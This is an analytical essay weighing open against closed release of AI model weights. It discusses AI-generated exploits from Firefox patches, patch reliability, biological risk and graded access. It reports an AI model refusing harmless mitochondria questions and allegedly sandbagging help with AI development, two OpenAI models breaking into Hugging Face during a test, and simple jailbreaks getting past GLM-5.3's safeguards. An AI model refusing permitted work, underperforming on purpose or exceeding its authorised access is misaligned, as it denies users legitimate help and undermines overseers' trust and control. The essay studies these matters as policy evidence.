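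Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 such reports. Of the 34 that curl had published by early November, 19 did not describe a security flaw, six described minor ones, and nine were still awaiting a verdict. One project is a small sample, and curl may have fewer serious flaws left than most. But Claude also seems to overstate the severity of flaws in general. In an analysis that VulnCheck cites, it rated 91.5 per cent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

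AI models can both find flaws and write patches, but their patches aren't reliable enough to clear the backlog. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the security company 1Password asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. Both models rarely repaired a flaw completely. They often blocked one way of exploiting it and left others open, or changed how the program behaved. They would probably do better on ordinary flaws.

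### When a patch gives away the flaw

A patch protects only the people who install it, and it shows attackers where the flaw was. Working backwards from a patch to an attack used to take rare expertise, which gave users some time to update. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches, and had produced 8 full attacks in a test on 21 patches for the core of Windows. The slowest Windows attack took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

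By October, a model that anyone could download was able to do the same kind of work. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 access to fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model built a working attack on each of six Firefox releases, and each attack cost about $1,000. The attacker could read files on a victim's computer as soon as the victim opened a web page. The six releases included every version current between 17 September and 26 October (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*).

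According to *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a report on a Russian Linux site, every attack in the experiment also relied on a previously unpublished flaw, which Mozilla closed on 27 October after Epoch alerted it. If all six attacks used the same flaw, they are weaker evidence than six independent successes. Epoch also spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Google's Chrome browser, and failed. A well-defended program could therefore still withstand this model, but it might not withstand the next one.

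The result also weakens two precautions that used to give defenders time. Mozilla describes security fixes in its public code as ordinary improvements until users have the update, and it normally keeps detailed reports private for several months afterwards. Neither precaution helps much if a cheap model can read the code and recognise the security fixes.

Researchers who find a flaw usually give the software's maker up to 90 days to fix it before they publish. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security expert Himanshu Anand objects that this custom assumes the finder is probably the only person who has noticed the flaw. That is less likely when many people are running similar models on the same code. Attackers are already quick once a flaw is public. Digital Today reports that they exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours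 after it was disclosed, and a flaw in another program, Marimo, less than ten hours after disclosure. These cases show how little time defenders have, though the attackers may not have used AI.

### Is half a year long enough?

If open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, defenders have roughly that long to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix installed. In May, Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Moody's, a credit-rating agency, found that flaws attackers are exploiting typically take three months to patch, according to an October headline in Infosecurity Magazine. If the first figure is the time to write a fix and the second is the time to install it, they add up to about three and a half months. That leaves about three months for finding and checking, so one flaw could get through the whole process in time.

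But the same few people have thousands of flaws to deal with. The two-week average also leaves out the slowest cases, because when Anthropic calculated it, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Many organisations then take a long time to install a patch, since they have to test it first and may have to shut down a system to apply it.

The defenders may also have had less than six months. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. If it kept to that schedule, the weights came out a little under five months after Glasswing began. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived, and found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts.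 Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in making Z.ai look reckless. Epoch's longer estimate of the lag suggests that GLM-5.3 may only match closed models somewhat older than Mythos Preview, but the attacks on Firefox show that it is still dangerous.

Half a year was probably long enough for organisations like Mozilla, which has paid engineers and can send an update to most of its users within days. It was too short for many volunteer projects, and for hospitals or factories that run old software and can seldom switch it off. A temporary lead therefore gives the most protection to people who already have good security.

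Defenders also have to keep looking for flaws after they finish a round of fixes. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. A stronger model will presumably find flaws that Mythos Preview missed. Wet hides gave some protection against any Greek fire siphon, but a patch closes only one flaw. The work should become easier if programmers remove old flaws faster than they write new ones, but nobody yet knows whether they will.

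### Biology, where nobody can send out a patch

Shevlane and Dafoe's questions have less comforting answers in biology. If a model helps someone make a new pathogen, no company can protect people by sending out an update, as it can with software. The first COVID-19 vaccines took less than a year to develop, but they built on decades of research, and billions of people still had to receive them. Nobody can make a vaccine against a pathogen that does not exist yet. More general defences, such as cleaner indoor air, stocks of protective equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, would work against many pathogens but take years to put in place.

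Suppose that a public model with some dangerous ability creates a 1 per cent risk of disaster each year until defences are ready, and that withholding the ability keeps it from attackers for six months. The 1 per cent is invented. If defences take nine months, as they might for software, withholding reduces the total risk by two-thirds, from 0.75 to 0.25 per cent. If they take five years, it reduces the risk by only about a tenth, from about 4.9 to 4.4 per cent.

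In both cases, however, the risk falls by about half a percentage point. If the disaster were a pandemic that killed a million people, that reduction would save 5,000 lives on average. So when the possible harm is large enough, a delay can be worth having even if it is too short for defenders to finish.

The calculation assumes that defenders work during the delay. If governments start to prepare only after a dangerous model becomes public, withholding it only postpones the same five years of exposure. This is a real risk in biology, because a health ministry that hears of a dangerous AI model has nothing like the list of flaws to fix that software companies had in April 2026.

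The danger from the models is also less certain in biology. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports, available by July 2025, from the US National Academies of Sciences and RAND. Both concluded that AI could not yet fully automate making a biological weapon and that an attacker would still need considerable expertise. RAND was much more worried about where general-purpose models were heading. The models have improved a great deal since then, and the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial did not have the latest ones either. A cautious developer might restrict biological abilities on weaker evidence than it would demand in software, because a mistake could kill many people and nobody could patch it.

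### Defenders on the wrong side of the gate

The security technologist Bruce Schneier thinks restriction does more harm than good. He wrote *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Foreign Policy, August 2026) in response to an incident in which two of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Hugging Face wanted to use a frontier model to analyse the attack and plan its defence, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards blocked this, so it used the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

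This case is embarrassing for supporters of restriction, since the rules locked out the victim of an attack by one of the restricted models. Developers can reply that they should vet more defenders and vet them faster. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing and its verification programme for security professionals into three tiers of access. Todd presents this as a widening in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. But a company that discovers a break-in at midnight can't wait for a vetting team, and a small company may not apply until it needs help.

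Schneier also argues that the leading developers are restricting something they do not control. Smaller, cheaper models can match frontier models if a better program directs them. A Czech company, Aisle, reproduced Anthropic's results this way, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which anyone can download, rivals the American models. Any remaining American lead is only a few months. Schneier concludes that limits on users, export controls and even a pause in research are "futile", and that the United States should make sure its defenders have the best models.

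The evidence about rivals largely supports him, though Aisle's result is weaker than it sounds, because a flaw is usually easier to find after someone else has announced that a model can find it, and Aisle has its own security business to promote. The bigger problem is that he treats a temporary lead as futile, when defenders can use those few months to fix flaws. Mozilla fixed more than a year's worth of flaws in one month of early access, so nobody could later use GLM-5.3 to exploit them.

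Schneier's argument is stronger for software that AI models write. If newer models will always be able to attack code that older models wrote, programmers need the strongest available model when they write the code. While a developer restricts its best model to a few dozen partners, everyone else writes less secure code, and its flaws will still be there when attackers get a comparable model.

### The case for open weights

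Advocates of open weights want users to control a model, not just have wider access to a company's service. James Marks, a retired American general who commanded the Army Intelligence Center, makes the military case in *There's a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems* (2026). He argues that no commander would accept a weapon or communications network that depended on a single supplier, yet the provider of a closed model can change it or cut off access overnight. With open weights, an army can inspect the model, adapt it and run it on its own computers for as long as it likes.

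Marks also worries about the power of the companies that decide what their models will answer. He cites reports that Fable 5 refused harmless biology questions, including basic ones about mitochondria. He also cites researchers' accusations that it gave deliberately worse help with advanced AI development, which could hold back competitors. If developers restrict answers to protect both the public and their own market, outsiders can't easily tell which motive lies behind a particular refusal.

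The government's 19-day recall of Anthropic's two best models in June shows that users can suddenly lose access to a model. But an army can get most of what Marks wants without anyone publishing the weights. It could pay a developer for a private copy to inspect and run on its own machines, and it could buy from several developers to avoid depending on one. The argument for publication is stronger for those who could never negotiate such a contract, such as university researchers, small companies and governments with little money.

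Outside scrutiny is a further benefit, as the Firefox experiment shows. Epoch AI could test GLM-5.3 without asking Z.ai, publish the unflattering result and warn Mozilla, which then closed the gap. A closed developer could have given Epoch similar access, but it could also have refused, or removed parts of the findings, as Anthropic did with METR's. But an attacker could run the same model without warning Mozilla.

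### Openness by degrees

Özcan and colleagues, at a Brussels think tank, propose a range of options between open and closed, with developers publishing a model's weights only as widely as they can show is safe. Most models would stay open to everyone. For a model that is risky but scientifically valuable, the developer could let only vetted researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank vets those who want to study its medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a closed environment without receiving a copy. Some models might be too dangerous to open at all.

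This would have helped with several of the problems that Schneier and Marks describe, because many more people could examine and use a restricted model. It has two weaknesses. First, the weights can leak if even one vetted researcher who downloads them loses them or passes them on. Second, graded release works only if the other developers with similar models follow similar rules, and Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that such rules do not yet exist. They point out that in 2025 Anthropic was restricting Claude Opus 4 because of its possible use in weapons, while DeepSeek's updated R1, which scored higher on general tests, was free to download.

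Z.ai tried a small version of graded release in August, when it gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights. If Z.ai kept to its schedule, the partners had about two weeks, roughly the time maintainers needed to patch one serious flaw.

The strongest argument against any form of open release is that nobody can recall published weights, as Tse and colleagues stressed. Licences are a poor substitute. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the Chinese military allegedly used its models anyway. Keeping a model closed for too long delays its benefits by some months, but opening it too early can do far more harm if someone discovers a new way to misuse it a year later.

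How much this matters depends on what else attackers can get, which is the first thing Shevlane and Dafoe would ask about them. Once one open-weight model can turn Firefox patches into attacks, a second one with the same ability adds little to the danger. The argument from irreversibility therefore applies mainly to the first developer whose release would make an ability impossible to withdraw.
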